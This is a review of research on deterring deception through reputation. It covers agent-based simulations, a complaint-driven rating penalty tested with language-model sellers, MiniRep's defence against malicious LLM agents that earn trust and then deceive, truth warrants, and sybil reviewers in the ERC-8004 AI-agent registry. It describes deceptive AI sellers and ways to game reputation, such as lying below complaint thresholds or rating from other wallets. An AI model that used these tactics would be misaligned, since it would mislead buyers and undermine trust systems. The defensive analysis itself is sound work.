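Punishers can't act against deceivers they mistake for cooperators, so somebody has to investigate, which lowers f. In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) simulated 100 agents who play a game with a common pot in random groups of five. Contributors pay in 1, the pot triples, and all participants share it equally. Agents can also stay out and receive 0.3. Open defectors and deceivers pay in nothing, but deceivers look like contributors, so ordinary punishers leave them alone.

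Punishers of open defection come in two types. Central punishers pay 0.7 towards enforcement before each game, whether or not anyone defects, while individual punishers pay 0.7 for each defector they meet. Interrogators, who look for deceivers, pay 0.5 for each apparent contributor they question and another 0.5 to punish each deceiver they catch. Contributors who do no policing pay a tax of 0.5 to those who do.

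The table gives long-run averages. Contributors include punishers and interrogators. The last two columns omit only the agents who stayed out. Under "always copy", agents adopt any strategy that earns more than their own. Under "usually copy", they are more likely to adopt such a strategy but don't always do so.

| Who enforces the rules | Deceivers possible? | Contributors, usually copy | Contributors, always copy | Defectors and deceivers, always copy |
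|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and individual punishers | No | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Central and individual punishers | Yes | 19% | 20% | 62% |
| Central punishers, separate interrogators | Yes | 19% | 19% | 59% |
| Individual punishers, separate interrogators | Yes | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Central punishers who also interrogate | Yes | 14% | 13% | 60% |
| Individual punishers who also interrogate | Yes | 28% | 77% | 16% |

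Cooperation recovered only when individual punishers also interrogated and agents always copied the better strategy. Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that decentralised enforcement works best, probably partly because central punishers keep losing payoff when there is almost nothing to punish. When central punishers also interrogated, cooperation began to grow only when the penalty for deception exceeded 800, a thousand times its normal value.

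The recovery may be fragile, because the jump from 28% to 77% seems to depend on how agents respond to tiny differences in payoff. The strength of copying in the "usually copy" runs was already 1,000, and at that strength the usual formula would make agents copy a strategy that earns just 0.01 more almost every time. Skilled deceivers also defeat the best arrangement in the table. In the model, skill reduces both the payoff agents give up to deceive and their risk of getting caught, and deception becomes the stable strategy as skill approaches its maximum.

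Honest agents bear the burden of this enforcement, and the burden per deceiver found is greatest when deceivers are rare. If one apparent contributor in a hundred is a deceiver, an interrogator spends 50 on questioning for each deceiver it questions, and in the main simulations it catches only half of those deceivers. Checking can also crowd out other information, as it did when players cross-checked gossip in Samu and Takács's experiment.

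### Penalties based on complaints

A platform can rely on customers to investigate sellers, but it must then decide which complaints to believe. Yang and colleagues designed a rating penalty for a marketplace that can never tell whether a seller's claims are true. Its only evidence is complaints, some of which satisfied buyers file by mistake. Yang and colleagues also assume that buyers examine trusted sellers less closely, so a good rating raises f.

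Their rule, CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), applies to a rating r between 0 and 1. In each round, the platform lowers the rating by

s(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the complaint rate, τ is the rate that the platform ignores, s is the overall severity, and λ sets how much harsher the penalty is for highly rated sellers. Ratings otherwise recover gradually.

To set τ, the platform treats the complaint rate of the sellers with the fewest complaints as the rate of honest mistakes and adds a margin. In the main simulations, τ was about 7.5%. With λ at about 3.6, the same excess complaints hurt a seller with a perfect rating 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero. This offsets an assumed fall in scrutiny, which the platform can't measure from complaints alone.

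A calculating seller can still lie a little. Let p₁ be the chance that a misled buyer complains, p₀ the chance that a satisfied buyer does, and m the margin. The seller avoids any penalty as long as the false share of the claims it adds is no more than

m × p₀/(p₁ − p₀).

Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain (p₀), 80% of misled buyers complain (p₁), and a seller loses its rating when its complaint rate is more than 50% above p₀ (m = 0.5). Then up to 3.3% of the seller's added claims can be false without penalty. Above that share, honesty is more profitable if losing the rating would lose the seller more sales than the lies attract. If only 7.5% of misled buyers complained, every added claim could be false without penalty. So the platform doesn't need to know which claims are true, but misled buyers must complain clearly more often than satisfied ones.

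In simulated markets with 30 merchants, honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP. They kept 96% under three established rating methods, 91% under a flat penalty, and 89% under CARP without the tolerance for mistaken complaints. CARP also gave the best combined result for misled buyers and honest sellers with all four language models that Yang and colleagues tested. But in this comparison, any merchant whose rating fell also received advice to reconsider its recent changes, and the rating penalty alone had barely reduced false claims.

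Buyers bear much of the harm, because the platform can act only after a lie has misled enough of them. It never learns of lies that buyers don't notice. In a separate test, language-model buyers chose a listing with invented features over an honest one for the same product at least 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues leave collusion by merchants for future work.

### Letting present evidence override a strong record

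A rating penalty also comes too late to stop a cheat that builds a good reputation in order to commit one large fraud. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to catch such cheats by checking what an agent is doing now. Its system combines several language-model agents' answers to the same question. If it weighted those answers by the agents' records alone, three trusted agents could agree on a wrong answer and outvote seven honest ones.

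MiniRep scores each answer by its agreement with the others and by a small language model's estimate of whether the answer is correct. Another program looks for signs of manipulation. Doubtful answers lose weight however good the agent's record is. MiniRep also caps the combined weight of agents built on the same model and doesn't count their agreement as independent evidence. It then combines the answers of seven of the ten agents before updating every agent's record.

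Zhang and colleagues made three of the ten agents malicious and compared MiniRep with seven other methods on 100 tasks of each type. On competition mathematics under attack, MiniRep answered 62% correctly and the best alternative 54%. Without attackers, it led by almost the same margin (67% to 59%), so much of its advantage probably comes from choosing better answers rather than from resisting manipulation. On programming tasks under attack, MiniRep scored 78.2% and the best alternative 77.9%. Without attackers, MiniRep did slightly worse than the best alternative.

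The evidence on agents that earn trust before deceiving is weaker still. In eight programming tests of this strategy, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once. When it won, it was by one to three tasks out of 100.

The method needs several agents to do the same job, so it can't help a buyer who deals with a single seller. It also requires knowing which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a registry could supply this information, but an attacker with many copies of one model has a strong incentive to misreport it. Honest agents built on a popular model also lose influence, and an honest agent that alone has the right answer may lose weight for disagreeing.

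### Staking money on the truth

In McNally and Jackson's model, raising d reduced the number of deceivers more than improving tracking did. Warrants can raise d at little cost to honest sellers, because only sellers whose claims prove false lose their stake. Warrants also reduced fraud among the GPT-4o sellers that Lei and colleagues studied, although apparently no seller lost a stake.

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) reports an online experiment with 250 people and 5,208 rounds of sales. Warrants affected sales almost twice as much as reputation signals did (regression coefficients of 0.31 and 0.16). They also brought a product's first sale forward by nearly half the length of the experiment, which suggests that an honest newcomer can use a warrant in place of a track record. Because the participants acted as consumers,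 the results show that buyers trust warrants but don't show whether human sellers become more honest when they can offer them.

Research on news sharing comes closer to testing honesty. *Truth warrants* (Nichols, 2025) reports three studies in which social media users could stake money on the accuracy of what they shared. The option raised the quality of the news they shared and made them less inclined to share false news even when sharing it was rewarding and they weren't accountable for accuracy. As with the GPT-4o sellers, the effect seems to go beyond the fear of losing a stake, perhaps because the option draws attention to accuracy.

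AEI, an American think tank, points out two weaknesses of warrants. Liars can make claims without one, and a warrant may make a false claim more credible until somebody challenges it. Someone also has to settle disputes. Retired judges would be credible but expensive, AEI notes, and many people distrust subject experts. Arbiters also become targets for pressure once their rulings matter.

If an arbiter upholds challenges against only a share j of false claims, a liar who stakes K loses jK on average, so stakes must be larger where enforcement is weak. Honest sellers get their stake back but can't use the money in the meantime. This matters most to newcomers with little capital, who also have no track record to offer instead.

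### The price of a new name

Kim and Murase's presumption of innocence fails if agents can become unknown whenever they like. A cheat that takes a free new name after every defection always receives help, however severe the punishment for bad reputations.

An entry fee makes new names less attractive, but honest newcomers pay it too. In the earlier example, a fraud is worth 20 weeks' profit, and a seller needs ten weeks at half earnings to build a record. The fee would have to be at least 14 weeks' profit to make repeated fraud unprofitable, and an honest newcomer would need 19 weeks to earn it back.

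A refundable deposit of 14 would deter the same fraud at a much lower cost to honest sellers. At a rate of 5%, each would lose 0.7 a year in interest, less than one week's profit. But the platform would have to decide who had committed fraud. If it could prove only half of all frauds, the deposit would have to double to 28.

Some platforms check sellers' identities to stop cheats from returning. Amazon and Taobao, for example, verify sellers' company registrations. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* notes that strict checks can shut out ordinary honest sellers, while looser ones let skilled cheats through, sometimes with several accounts each. Platforms that profit from growth also have little incentive to turn sellers away.

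### The reputation registry now open to AI agents

In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed three public registries for AI agents, which would record identities, customer feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. They wanted security to match the stakes of the task, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. In their August 2025 draft, an agent that accepted a job would authorise the client to leave feedback.

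The version that went live in January 2026 is more open. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it, but an owner can get around this rule by rating from another wallet. By mid-May, the registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three blockchains in the study. The registries had recorded more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings, but at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

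Many reviewers' wallets also received their first funds from a common source, which suggests that one person controlled several of them. The study flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers on this basis. Removing their ratings would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base with no ratings. Some of the flagged reviewers could be honest, since unrelated customers of one currency exchange might also share a funding source.

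The study recommends tying each rating to a verifiable payment or task, limiting the influence of wallets with the same funder, and making influence more expensive when more money is at stake. Requiring payment records would exclude the cheapest fakes, but an owner could still pay their own agent from a second wallet and get the money back. The requirement would also disqualify most existing ratings. On Base, only 6% of reviewers had ever made a payment of the relevant kind, so an honest new agent might wait a long time for its first rating that counts.

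*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, would attach penalties to a lasting identity that links an agent's registrations on different blockchains, so an agent that dropped one registration and made another would keep its bad record. This helps only if the lasting identity is hard to replace.

Buyers can also limit how much a seller can gain from a false reputation. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent that bases payments directly on reputation scores can put an unlimited sum at risk, and it proposes a payment system that limits the influence of fake identities. A simple cap on payments shows how such protection might restrict trade. If new names are free and a new seller earns half the usual amount for ten weeks, repeated fraud stops being profitable only if a seller can never take more than six weeks' profit at once. The cap would have to cover established sellers too, because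 a cheat can trade honestly for any length of time before committing fraud. Buyers would then have to forgo larger deals even with honest sellers.
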